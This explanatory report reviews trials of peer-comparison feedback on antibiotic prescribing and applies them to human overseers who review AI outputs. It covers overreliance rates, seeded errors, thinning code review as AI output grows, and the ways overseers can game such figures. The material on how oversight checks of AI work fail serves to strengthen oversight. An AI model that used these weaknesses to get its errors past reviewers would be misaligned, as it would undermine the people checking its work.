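Prescribing fell by about 16 percentage points in the peer-comparison group and by 11 in the control group, so the emails can explain only about a third of the fall. That effect is still substantial, because if the peer-comparison group had improved only as much as the controls, its rate would have ended at about 9%, more than twice the actual figure.

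Meeker and colleagues found statistically significant effects for peer comparison and justification, but not for suggested alternatives. The estimates for peer comparison and suggested alternatives are almost the same, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the results don't show that peer comparison works better. Justification did at least as well as peer comparison, without telling clinicians how their colleagues had performed.

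The benchmark became very hard to meet as prescribing fell. Each clinician's rate usually covered the most recent 20 relevant visits. Once a tenth of clinicians had a rate of zero, a single unnecessary prescription in those visits would trigger the "too many unnecessary antibiotics" email. A clinician who prescribed unnecessarily at 5% of visits would have about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in any 20.

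The clinicians were also volunteers. About 72% of those invited had signed up, and the ones who declined might have responded differently.

### A pilot in which everyone improved

Before the main trial, the same team piloted the three interventions at one large clinic in Chicago (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*). They randomly assigned 28 clinicians to the eight possible combinations of interventions. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before the pilot to 5.2% during it. None of the three interventions had a statistically significant link to the fall.

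The four clinicians who received no intervention improved too, from 7 unnecessary prescriptions in 57 visits to 5 in 136. Ten doctors at the same clinic who weren't in the pilot changed much less, from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying it. The participants had also taken a course on the guidelines and received up to $300 a month, either of which could have helped. The doctors who didn't take part may also have been less interested in changing.

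Comparing only the declines in prescribing would exaggerate the effect of peer comparison, because the clinicians who received the emails started at a higher rate. Prescribing fell by 24.4 percentage points from 29.5% among clinicians who received the emails, alone or with another intervention, and by 10.6 points from 15.9% among the rest, so both groups finished at about 5%. With so few clinicians, chance had put more of the heavy prescribers in the email group.

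After adjusting for each clinician's earlier prescribing, the researchers found that the odds of an unnecessary prescription were 55% lower with peer comparison. The confidence interval ran from 82% lower to 11% higher, so the pilot is compatible with a large benefit or with none. Any intervention would also have had little room to show an effect, because almost nobody was still prescribing unnecessarily. In their review, Tang and colleagues ranked comparison combined with praise as the most effective approach, but they based that ranking on two trials, including this pilot.

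As a safety check, the researchers in the pilot looked for patients who had gone without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a bacterial infection. In eight cases, an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped. None of the eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups.

### Letters to high-prescribing practices

English health officials tested a much cheaper kind of feedback on a national scale. In *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016) used public records to find general practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top 20% for their area. They randomly assigned 791 practices to receive letters and 790 to receive nothing.

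In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer, the government's most senior medical adviser, wrote to all 3,227 GPs in the first group to tell them that their practice prescribed antibiotics at a higher rate than 80% of practices in the area. The letter suggested three ways to prescribe less: giving patients advice on self-care, offering a delayed prescription and discussing the issue with colleagues. It came with a leaflet to use with patients.

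Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 people for the practices that received letters and 131.3 for the others. The 3.3% difference is small but statistically very clear. Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that it amounted to 73,406 fewer items, or about 23 for each GP who was sent a letter, which is less than one a week.

This trial avoided the Chicago pilot's main problem. The practices didn't know they were in a trial, and the control group heard nothing, so its doctors had no reason to act as if they were being watched. However, the researchers measured all antibiotics, whether or not the patient needed them, so the results can't show whether doctors changed the right decisions. An overseer's acceptance rate has the same limitation.

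The trial also can't separate the effects of the letter's comparison, eminent sender and practical advice, as *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (2020), a systematic review, points out. In December 2014, Hallsworth and colleagues randomly assigned the same practices again, this time to receive either posters and leaflets aimed at patients or nothing. These materials had no significant effect on prescribing.

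The Chief Medical Officer's letter worked again when officials repeated it in 2017, according to *A systematic review of national interventions and policies to optimize antibiotic use* (2024). In *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*, Gold, Ratajczak and colleagues (2021) studied a different version of the letter in 920 practices whose prescribing had risen by more than 4% a year for two years. In March 2018, 448 of them received a letter stating that 80% of practices in England had reduced or stabilised their prescribing, while theirs was in the minority that had increased it. The letter had no detectable effect over the following months.

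Many of these practices were not especially heavy prescribers. The researchers included practices from the 20th to the 95th percentile, so some still prescribed less than most others and may have seen no reason to change. Prescribing also fell in both groups during the trial, as one would expect because the researchers chose practices whose prescribing had recently risen. Without a control group, officials could easily have concluded that the letter had worked.

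### Individual figures or clinic figures

Hallsworth's letters gave doctors a figure for their whole practice, because the public records didn't identify individual prescribers. In *Improving antibiotic prescribing for pediatric acute respiratory tract infections*, Clegg, Ezzo and colleagues (2021) tested whether individual figures work better. They studied 26 family medicine practices in Virginia and the Carolinas, some with several clinics. All the practices received education and a monthly report on how often each clinic followed the guidelines for treating children with colds, sinusitis and ear infections. Half the practices, chosen at random, also received figures for each clinician.

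| Infection | Guideline care with clinic figures only | Improvement | Guideline care with individual figures too | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colds | 77.1% | 17.0 points | 87.1% | 23.2 points |
| Sinusitis | 73.8% | 16.5 points | 77.0% | 24.9 points |
| Ear infections | 76.8% | 18.5 points | 82.4% | 26.2 points |

Across the three infections, practices with individual figures improved by 24.8 points on average, and practices without them improved by 17.3. The gap of about 7.5 points is good evidence that adding individual figures helps, and agrees with the pattern Ivers and colleagues found across trials.

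The trial can't show how much the clinic-level figures helped, because every practice received them. The 17-point improvement could also have come from the education or from a general trend. The researchers chose practices with below-target scores for treating colds, and some of them would probably have improved anyway.

Clinicians who received individual feedback in this trial could see the scores of named colleagues at the same clinic, and those colleagues could see theirs. Concern for reputation may explain part of the extra improvement, so a private report might lead to less improvement.

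The quality of care may also have improved less than the scores did. Clinicians in both groups began recording more colds and sinusitis and fewer ear infections. Clegg and colleagues suspect that the education led to more accurate diagnoses, but a change in how clinicians label illnesses can raise the scores even if treatment stays the same. The share of sick children who received any antibiotic stayed at 25% in the group with individual figures and rose from 25% to 27% in the other. The researchers had expected little change, because two of the three measures were about choosing the right antibiotic, not avoiding one.

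### What happens when feedback stops

The evidence suggests that people keep some of their new habits after peer-comparison reports end, at least for a year or so. Peer comparison would be much cheaper if the habits lasted without continued reports.

Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices in Meeker's trial for another 12 months after all three interventions ended. The infectious-disease news service CIDRAP reported the results in *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* (2017):

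| Group | Unnecessary prescribing when the interventions ended | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The rates in the first column are about one percentage point higher than the original trial's estimates for month 18, but the pattern is the same. Prescribing rose in all three intervention groups after the interventions stopped, while it kept falling in the control group. After a year, only the peer-comparison group still had a significantly lower prescribing rate than the control group.

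Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. They also point out that the other two interventions relied on pop-up prompts, and clinicians may have noticed the absence of those sooner than the absence of a monthly email.

The lasting benefit may be smaller than the table suggests. Before the trial began, the peer-comparison group already prescribed less than the control group (19.9% against 24.1%). By the end of the follow-up, its rate had fallen by 13.6 points and the control group's by 12.3. The proportional difference was larger, with falls of 68% and 51%. Linder's analysis adjusted for differences between practices and clinicians and still found an advantage, but the emails may not account for the whole 5.5-point gap.

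Doctors in Pennsylvania lost more of their improvement, nearly half, after the feedback ended. Harrigan, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, followed 29 primary care practices that had received one teaching session and then monthly peer-comparison reports until the funding ran out. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before the scheme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months afterwards.

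Some of that rebound was seasonal, because the later period contained more autumn and winter months, when doctors prescribe more antibiotics. After Harrigan and colleagues adjusted for season and for differences between patients, the odds of a prescription for illnesses that rarely need antibiotics were 20% higher than during the scheme but still 32% lower than before it. Every practice had received the feedback, so there was no control group, and growing national concern about antibiotics could explain part of the lasting improvement.

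In another trial, described by Harrigan and colleagues, Gerber and colleagues gave paediatricians quarterly feedback on their use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and which doctors try to hold in reserve. Prescribing of these drugs fell by half, but twelve months after the feedback ended, the paediatricians were doing no better than the control group. Harrigan and colleagues think their own reports may have had a more lasting effect because they were monthly and covered only two simple measures, though with so few studies this is only a guess.

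In Clegg's trial, practices that stopped receiving individual figures after 26 months kept their gains for another year, but they continued to receive clinic-level reports throughout that year. The result suggests that an organisation could start with individual figures and later switch to a cheaper group report. It does not show whether the gains would last if all feedback stopped.

The reviews found that schemes that gave feedback once had larger effects on average than schemes that repeated it. But when researchers followed clinicians after regular feedback ended, their performance usually declined. This follow-up evidence is more relevant to an organisation deciding whether to continue feedback, because it comes from the same clinicians over time, and it favours continuing, perhaps less often.

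### How much improvement to expect

Peer comparison is more likely than not to improve prescribing, usually by a few percentage points. Ivers and colleagues found similar effects when they looked at prescribing alone. Results in other reviews are similarly mixed. In the 2020 review of behavioural interventions, peer comparison improved doctors' decisions in four of seven trials. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), a review of randomized trials, found that feedback and accountability reduced unnecessary prescribing more consistently than communication training, diagnostic tests or digital tools used alone. It compared the direction of the results and did not estimate an average effect.

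A health service designing feedback should expect more from targeting a common and clearly unnecessary practice than one that most doctors have already given up. The case for giving doctors individual figures is fairly strong, because a randomized trial and the pattern across trials both support it. The evidence for using the best peers as the benchmark is weaker, because Meeker's trial shows that such a scheme can work but didn't compare it with the same emails using an average instead.

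Cheap feedback can be worthwhile even if its effect is small. Hallsworth's letters changed less than one prescription a week per doctor, but they cost little to send and reached thousands of doctors at once. Monthly individual reports cost more to produce, so a health service would need a larger improvement to justify them.

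## Designing feedback that overseers can act on

No trial has tested peer comparison among AI overseers, so the case for it depends on how closely their work resembles prescribing. In a few short experiments, people working with an AI received feedback or saw other people's opinions. This mostly changed how often they followed the AI, and did less to help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A useful feedback report therefore has to show an overseer what she missed and what to do differently, as well as her score.

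### Does the prescribing evidence carry over?

The argument that peer-comparison feedback corrects overreliance on AI is an analogy between overseers and doctors. Both make many similar decisions, mostly alone, and rarely learn how their colleagues decide or which of their own decisions were mistakes. Many doctors prescribed better once researchers gave them this information, so overseers should improve too if they receive it.

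One weakness of peer comparison is that overseers can rely on AI too little as well as too much. A doctor who prescribes more antibiotics for colds than her colleagues knows she should prescribe fewer, because fewer is always better, but an overseer who accepts more outputs than her colleagues may be right. The solution is to choose a measure for which lower is always better. Meeker's team did this by counting only unnecessary prescriptions. The overreliance rate does the same for overseers, as long as the organisation reports the under-reliance rate beside it.

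That reply is incomplete, because a doctor can usually recognise a cold, while an overseer doesn't know which outputs are wrong. The easiest way for her to accept fewer wrong outputs is to accept fewer outputs altogether. Whether she can do better than that depends on why she missed the errors. A reminder may be enough if she didn't look, but it won't help if she looked and saw nothing wrong. Of the 12 errors Overseer A accepted, she had already made 10 herself before she saw the AI's answer, so more effort alone would probably not have prevented most of them.

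People often fail to look at the evidence they have, though. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation in which a computer told students when to act. The students knew that their instruments were always right and that the computer sometimes wasn't. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, all of which the instruments contradicted. They also underestimated the computer's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Feedback could plausibly reduce errors like these, because the students already had all the information they needed to catch them.

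Another weakness is that missed AI errors usually go unnoticed, unlike prescriptions, which are recorded. Organisations can create a record with seeded errors and second reviews, but these produce only a few cases per person. Feedback based on so few cases may still work. Meeker's emails usually covered a clinician's 20 most recent relevant visits, about as many cases as the wrong outputs A sees in a month, and they reduced prescribing. An overseer can't remember an error she never noticed, so her report has to show it to her.

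The AI may change between feedback reports. Comparisons with colleagues remain valid if everyone switches to the new version at the same time, but comparisons with an overseer's own past become unreliable, since her results may improve only because the new version's errors are more obvious. Planting the same kinds of error before and after the switch shows whether she is still checking, but not how well she handles the new version's own mistakes. Earlier advice can also become less useful. An overseer who has learned to check dates gains little if the new version gets dates right and misreads policies.

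The prescribing trials are therefore good evidence that professionals respond to figures about their own work, but much weaker evidence that such figures would lead overseers to catch more errors. Even if the median improvement in Ivers's review carried over in full, A would go only from 60% to about 57% and would catch roughly one more error every two months.

### When people see someone else's answer

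In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had online workers decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer for each of 20 reviews and was right on 15. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw the answer of a peer who had judged the review without the AI.

When the peers agreed with the AI on about 77% of reviews, participants' overreliance rate fell by 12 percentage points, but their underreliance rate rose by 6. When the peers disagreed with the AI more often, overreliance fell further and underreliance rose further. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

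Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the share of errors caught rises by 12 points and the share of right outputs rejected rises by 6, accuracy improves only if the AI errs on more than about a third of cases. A's AI errs on 20 of 400 cases a month. If her rates changed by the same amounts, she would catch two or three more errors a month and reject about 23 more right outputs.

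Participants followed the AI's wrong answers less often even when the peer agreed with those answers, so they were not simply copying the peer. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the amount of disagreement to judge how good the AI was in general, instead of working out who was right about each review. An overseer who learns only that her colleagues accept fewer outputs could react the same way. In a second experiment with 516 people, the results were similar whether participants believed the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

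Letting people choose when to see a second opinion may work better, but the evidence is weak. In a third experiment, with 336 people, two of the three groups could request one. Under-reliance still rose in these groups, and the fall in overreliance was not statistically significant. Only about a third of those who could ask did. The researchers then looked at 31 people who asked for at least one opinion from peers who usually agreed with the AI. These people accepted 47% of wrong suggestions, compared with 61% among similar people without that option, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. But they had chosen to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with, and 31 people are too few to rule out a rise in under-reliance.

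### When people see their own mistakes

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested feedback on people's own performance. Its 249 online participants answered each logic question, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. They completed two rounds of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each round. Between the rounds, everyone answered four more questions. About half then saw the right answers, with an explanation of each mistake they had made.

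After each round, participants guessed how many questions they had answered correctly. The feedback made these guesses more accurate. Among people who had misjudged themselves in the first round, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the feedback did not clearly improve participants' decisions. In the second round, those who had received it were no more accurate than those who hadn't, and their reliance on the AI was no more appropriate.

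The average may hide opposite effects. Among people who received feedback, those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% correct to 55%, while those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%, though this gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators learned how capable they were and began to feel superior to the AI.

Luck could explain much of this pattern too. People who do better than they expected on six questions have probably been lucky, and those who do worse have probably been unlucky. Both groups would then move toward the overall average of 57% even if the feedback had no effect. An organisation that sorted its overseers by one month's figures would see the same shift, and might wrongly conclude that its reports had made its best overseers perform worse.

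Showing people the AI's mistakes has a different risk. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two rounds of ten reviews, three of the four groups practised "debugging" the AI on eight more, half of which it had misjudged. They judged whether each verdict was right, corrected the AI's highlighting of the words that supposedly supported it, and immediately learned what they had missed.

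After the practice, participants switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the practice may not have caused them. Either way, it didn't produce the improvement He and colleagues had expected. Participants already underrated the AI, guessing that it was right on about 58% of reviews, and a practice set full of mistakes was unlikely to correct that.

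A monthly report that contains only missed errors would be an even more lopsided sample, because the AI is wrong in every case. The organisation should therefore print the AI's overall accuracy beside these errors.

### When people know they must answer for their decisions

An overseer who receives a personal report also learns that someone is checking her work, which may affect her as much as the figures do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, made students accountable for different aspects of their performance in a flight simulation. Students accountable for their overall performance or for accurate decisions showed less automation bias. An employer that holds overseers accountable mainly for speed should not expect the same benefit.

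*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result from a simulated combat task. The 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable. Experienced pilots probably feel responsible for their flights whatever a researcher tells them, and many radiologists may feel the same about their scans. Accountability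 could make more difference to staff who assume that nobody will look at their approvals.

### Overseers who already catch most errors

Comparison can make good performers worse by drawing them toward the average, which is known as the boomerang effect. Schultz and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, told households in San Marcos, California, how their electricity use compared with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more.

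Some drift would have happened anyway, because a household with unusually low use one week tends to use more the next. But the researchers added a smiling face to the message for some of the low users, chosen at random, and these households' use stayed low. This suggests that approval can prevent the effect.

An overseer who accepts only 20% of wrong outputs might likewise relax if she learned that the average was 40%. Her report should leave out the average, as Meeker's emails did, and compare her with the best peers. It should also say plainly that her result is good. Her manager could ask how she catches so many errors and share her methods with others.

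The boomerang effect could also raise the under-reliance rate. A rejects only 1% of correct outputs, while her typical peer rejects 5%. If A saw her peer's figure, she might conclude that rejecting more would be acceptable. The organisation should take both benchmarks from the same group of colleagues, chosen because they catch many errors while rejecting few correct outputs.

### A sample monthly report

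Suppose A reviews claim decisions that an AI drafts for an insurer. Her report could begin with a table. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the best peers' figures are invented.

| | Your result | Likely range | Best peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts you accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 39% to 78% | 25% |
| Right drafts you rejected | 4 of 380 (1%) | 0.4% to 2.7% | 2% |

The rest of the report could fit on the same page:

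> The AI was right on 95% of the drafts you reviewed, and you rarely rejected a correct one. You stopped 8 of the 20 wrong drafts, while colleagues with the best results stop about 15 of 20. Luck may have affected your result, because it is based on only 20 drafts. Please look again at two drafts that left out a policy term that should have reduced or prevented the payment. The first approved a £4,200 water damage claim, but the plumber's report on page 3 describes a leak that had lasted for months, and the policy excludes gradual leaks. The second approved the full £1,900 for a stolen camera, but the policy pays at most £1,000 for a single item. This month, when you get a water damage or theft claim, please write down the exclusions and limits that might apply before you open the AI's draft.

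The range for A's overreliance rate includes the group average of 40% but not the best peers' 25%. This is good evidence that she misses more than the best peers do, but not that she is worse than most of her colleagues. Later reports should combine several months of data to narrow the range, as long as the AI hasn't changed.

The insurer should choose missed cases that most of A's colleagues caught. Otherwise she may reasonably reply that nobody could have spotted the problem. The sentence about what the two drafts have in common also matters, because the corrected drafts alone might teach A only about a leak and a camera. In Hydari's phishing study, pages that explained how scammers exploit people worked better than pages with an annotated copy of the email.

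The suggested action makes A form a view before the AI can influence her. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, similar methods, such as making people decide before they see the AI's advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Lu and colleagues warn that such methods can also increase under-reliance, so the insurer should check both rows of A's table the following month.

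The action also has to fit into her working day. If each note takes a minute, writing one for all 400 claims would take almost seven hours a month, so the report limits notes to two types of claim. If A doesn't know which exclusions apply, she will have nothing to write, and the insurer should teach her the policy instead. In Ivers's review of feedback to clinicians, an action plan was one of the features associated with larger effects.

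### Following up in steps

The response to a poor figure should become more demanding only as the evidence gets stronger. The insurer could use steps like these:

| Overreliance rate | Response |
|---|---|
| Inside the 95% control limits | She receives the ordinary report, and nobody contacts her manager |
| Above the 95% limit | A specialist confirms the errors, her manager checks her workload, and the insurer plants more errors in her work |
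| Above the 95% limit on the new errors | A colleague with good results goes through the missed cases with her, and she gets paid time to practise |
| Above the 99.8% limit on further errors, after that help | She retrains, and someone else also reviews her riskiest claims until she passes a test |

A would receive only the ordinary report this month, because her figure is just inside the 95% limit. A false flag at the next step up would take a few hours of other people's time and have little effect on her. The step that restricts her work requires poor results on three separate sets of errors, so she is unlikely to reach it by chance. She should return to ordinary reports as soon as her results on new errors are back inside the limits.

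The insurer should also compare flags across handlers. If several handlers miss the same exclusion, correcting the AI or training the whole team would be quicker than coaching each handler separately.

### When the real problem is workload

Feedback can't help an overseer who has too little time. Suppose an overseer needs five minutes to check a draft properly, but her caseload allows an average of only three. She can check 60% of her drafts and must approve the rest unread. Even if she catches every error in the drafts she checks, she will accept about 40% of the drafts that contain errors. If her colleagues have the same caseload, their average will also be about 40%, so a comparison will make everyone look normal.

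AI can create this problem quickly because it adds work to review without adding reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

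The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
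| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had run out of time, not that a few individuals had become careless. A reviewer who kept commenting at her old pace would have seen her comment rate fall because more work arrived. She could not have acted on personal feedback about that rate, because only her managers could change how much work she received.

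The study doesn't show that reviewers missed more errors. Someone can read code carefully and approve it without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues caution that reversals are a crude measure and miss many defects. They also found that AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, so reviewers weren't paying less attention to AI-written code in particular.

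Human review can also decline unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. If so, limiting how much one person can submit might help more than sending feedback to every reviewer.

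An organisation should check for a workload problem before it sends overseers peer comparisons. If the same overseers accept more wrong outputs in busy weeks than in quiet ones, lack of time is a likely cause. A stronger test is to halve the caseload of ten randomly chosen overseers for a month and plant errors at the same rate in everyone's work. If those ten accept 20% of the planted errors while their colleagues still accept 40%, the organisation has good reason to reduce workloads before trying feedback.

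He and colleagues recommend that companies plan for review capacity as well as output, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A's employer faces a similar choice, because at her current caseload she has time to check about 240 of her 400 drafts. The insurer can hire more handlers, send her fewer drafts, or choose which 240 she checks. If it chooses the largest and most unusual claims, it should record the other 160 as unreviewed instead of asking her to sign them.

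## How overseers can game the figures

Gaming a figure means improving it without improving the work it is meant to measure. Once overseers know how their employer measures their reliance on AI, most could improve their figures without catching more of the AI's mistakes.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that when central banks began to steer by a particular measure of the money supply, its previously stable relationship with national income tended to break down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls presenting this idea at a conference in Sydney in 1975 as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the idea to his paper *Problems of Monetary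 Management*.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was an employment office that rated its staff on how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

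### Rejecting outputs for show

Suppose the insurer compares its claims handlers by acceptance rate. Overseer A accepted 388 of 400 drafts (97%), including 12 that were wrong. Her report shows that her peers accept 92%. To match them, she can accept only 368 of 400, so the next month she rejects 20 randomly chosen drafts that she would otherwise have accepted.

*Extra errors caught = 20 × 12 ÷ 388 ≈ 0.6*

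*Right drafts thrown away = 20 × 376 ÷ 388 ≈ 19.4*

| | A before | A after (on average) | Typical peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Wrong drafts accepted (of 20) | 12 | 11.4 | 8 |
| Right drafts rejected (of 380) | 4 | 23.4 | 20 |

More than half the time, A's 20 extra rejections won't catch any errors. If the drafts are yes-or-no decisions, the share of correct final decisions falls from 96% to 91%. The AI alone would have got 95% right, so A was slightly better than no overseer and is now clearly worse, even though her acceptance rate has become normal.

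A could also do this in good faith. If she takes the report seriously and starts rejecting any draft that makes her slightly uneasy, the result will be the same unless she tends to feel more uneasy about drafts that contain errors.

The overreliance rate is harder to improve this way. To match her peers' 40%, A would have to reject so many drafts at random that her acceptance rate would fall to about 65%, and somebody would notice.

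### Edits, review time and first answers

If the insurer counts a draft as accepted only when the handler sends it unchanged, she can keep a draft from being counted by moving a comma. The same trick would work on a careless version of Hunter's reliance drill that counted any edit to a draft with a planted error as a catch. Measuring how much of the AI's text remains doesn't help, because she can reword three paragraphs and leave the wrong figure in the fourth. The organisation should check whether the error is still there, which is easy with planted errors because it knows where it put them.

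Review time is even easier to inflate. A handler can open ten drafts in separate tabs, answer her email for ten minutes and then approve all ten. The software will record ten minutes for each. Counting only the time she spends scrolling or typing would stop this trick, but she could still inflate the figure by scrolling through drafts without reading them.

Measures based on first answers depend on the overseer giving her honest opinion before she sees the AI's. Someone who never changes her first answer has a switch rate of zero and a perfect score for relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers she keeps when the AI is wrong. She can also improve her relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers she changes when the AI is right, by entering wrong answers on purpose. Overseer A switched in 36 of 40 such cases, or 90%. If she deliberately gave the wrong first answer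 on 40 easy claims that the AI got right, and then switched, she would score 76 out of 80, or 95%. Her false first answers would not change Guo's reliance loss or discrimination loss in this example, because those depend on how many final decisions she gets right and how many an ideal decision-maker would get right.

### Hard cases and advance warnings

An overseer can also lower her overreliance rate by choosing her cases. In the earlier example, typical handlers accepted 60% of omissions and 20% of wrong figures, or 40% overall. Suppose one of them starts passing long claims, where omissions are common, to a colleague. If only 5 of the next 20 AI errors she reviews are omissions, she will accept about 6 of the 20 and her rate will fall to 30%. If the colleague is equally good but now gets 15 omissions and 5 wrong figures, he will accept about 10 and look worse than average. Together they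 will still accept about 16 of 40 errors, the same as before.

Case-mix adjustment would remove this advantage, but handlers may be good at spotting difficulties that nobody records, such as an illegible invoice.

Handlers can also game the figures if they have a third option besides accepting or rejecting a draft, such as returning it as "more information needed". If the insurer counts returned drafts as neither accepted nor rejected, handlers can keep doubtful drafts out of both error rates by returning them.

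Seeded errors have a different weakness: handlers can warn each other about them. Suppose all 20 of A's wrong drafts contained seeded errors and a colleague warned her about 5 of them. If she rejects those 5 and accepts 60% of the other 15, she will accept 9 of the 20, and her rate will be 45% instead of 60%. The insurer can check for this by comparing handlers who saw the same seeded error at different times. If 40% of the first ten to see it accepted it, but only 10% of the last ten did, handlers have probably been warning each other.

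Banning such conversations would be a mistake. A handler who tells her colleagues that the AI keeps missing the exclusion for gradual leaks is doing what her employer should want, and she often can't tell whether the error she found was planted.

### Do professionals game this kind of feedback?

Some overseers game their figures, although researchers disagree about how common this is. The best evidence comes from feedback on antibiotic prescribing, where a clinician can improve her figure by changing the recorded diagnosis. Suppose she sees 100 patients with bronchitis, which rarely needs an antibiotic, and prescribes one to 20 of them. If she records 10 of those 20 as having pneumonia instead, her rate of unnecessary prescribing falls from 20% to 11%, even though she treats every patient the same way as before.

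Percival, Dukes and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing*, looked for such gaming at seven walk-in clinics in Iowa. From November 2021, each clinician could see how often she prescribed antibiotics for listed respiratory and ear conditions that never need them, and how she compared with her peers. A visit counted only if the record contained no other diagnosis that might justify an antibiotic, so adding one such diagnosis removed the visit from the figures. The study covered 445,349 visits to 143 clinicians.

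| | Before feedback | During feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a monitored diagnosis | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Monitored visits with an antibiotic | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| All visits with an antibiotic | 23.1% | 23.7% |

The measured figure improved, but the share of all patients who received an antibiotic did not. After adjusting for the pandemic, the season and differences between patients, Percival and colleagues estimated that use of the monitored diagnoses fell by 24% when the feedback began and kept falling. Antibiotic use across all visits fell by 8% at first but then rose by about 1% a month, a rate that would cancel the initial drop in about nine months.

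The researchers also interviewed ten clinicians, and some admitted to changing their codes. A physician assistant who still treated patients the same way said, "I've only changed how I play the computer game." Others said they had learned they had been coding wrongly, so part of the shift may have been honest correction. There were also no comparison clinics, and the pandemic changed which illnesses people brought to a walk-in clinic. The interviews leave little doubt that some gaming took place, but the 24% is not an estimate of how much gaming there was.

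By contrast, *Improving antimicrobial prescribing for upper respiratory infections in the emergency department* (Jones, Fabre and colleagues, 2021) concluded that a change in diagnostic coding was unlikely to explain the improvement it found. The study compared three departments where doctors received peer-comparison feedback with two where they didn't. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 22.0% to 15.2% with feedback and barely changed without it (23.0% to 23.8%). There was no significant trend in diagnoses of bronchitis, sore throat or sinusitis. However, the results section describes this check as covering the control hospitals, where doctors received no feedback and so had no reason to game the figures.

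Their figures for all respiratory infections are more persuasive, because doctors could not have lowered them by moving patients from one respiratory diagnosis to another. The share of patients who received an antibiotic fell from 35.9% to 30.6% with feedback, while it rose from 38.1% to 40.6% without it.

The Iowa clinicians may have had more reason to game their figures than the emergency doctors did. Supervisors discussed the figure with them in performance reviews, and Percival and colleagues suspect that this and the limited training encouraged them to change their codes. The emergency doctors received an automated email twice a year and a dashboard that hid their colleagues' names. Their main incentive to take part was credit toward keeping their professional certification. But the two groups differed in their jobs, their patients and the years covered, so this comparison is only suggestive.

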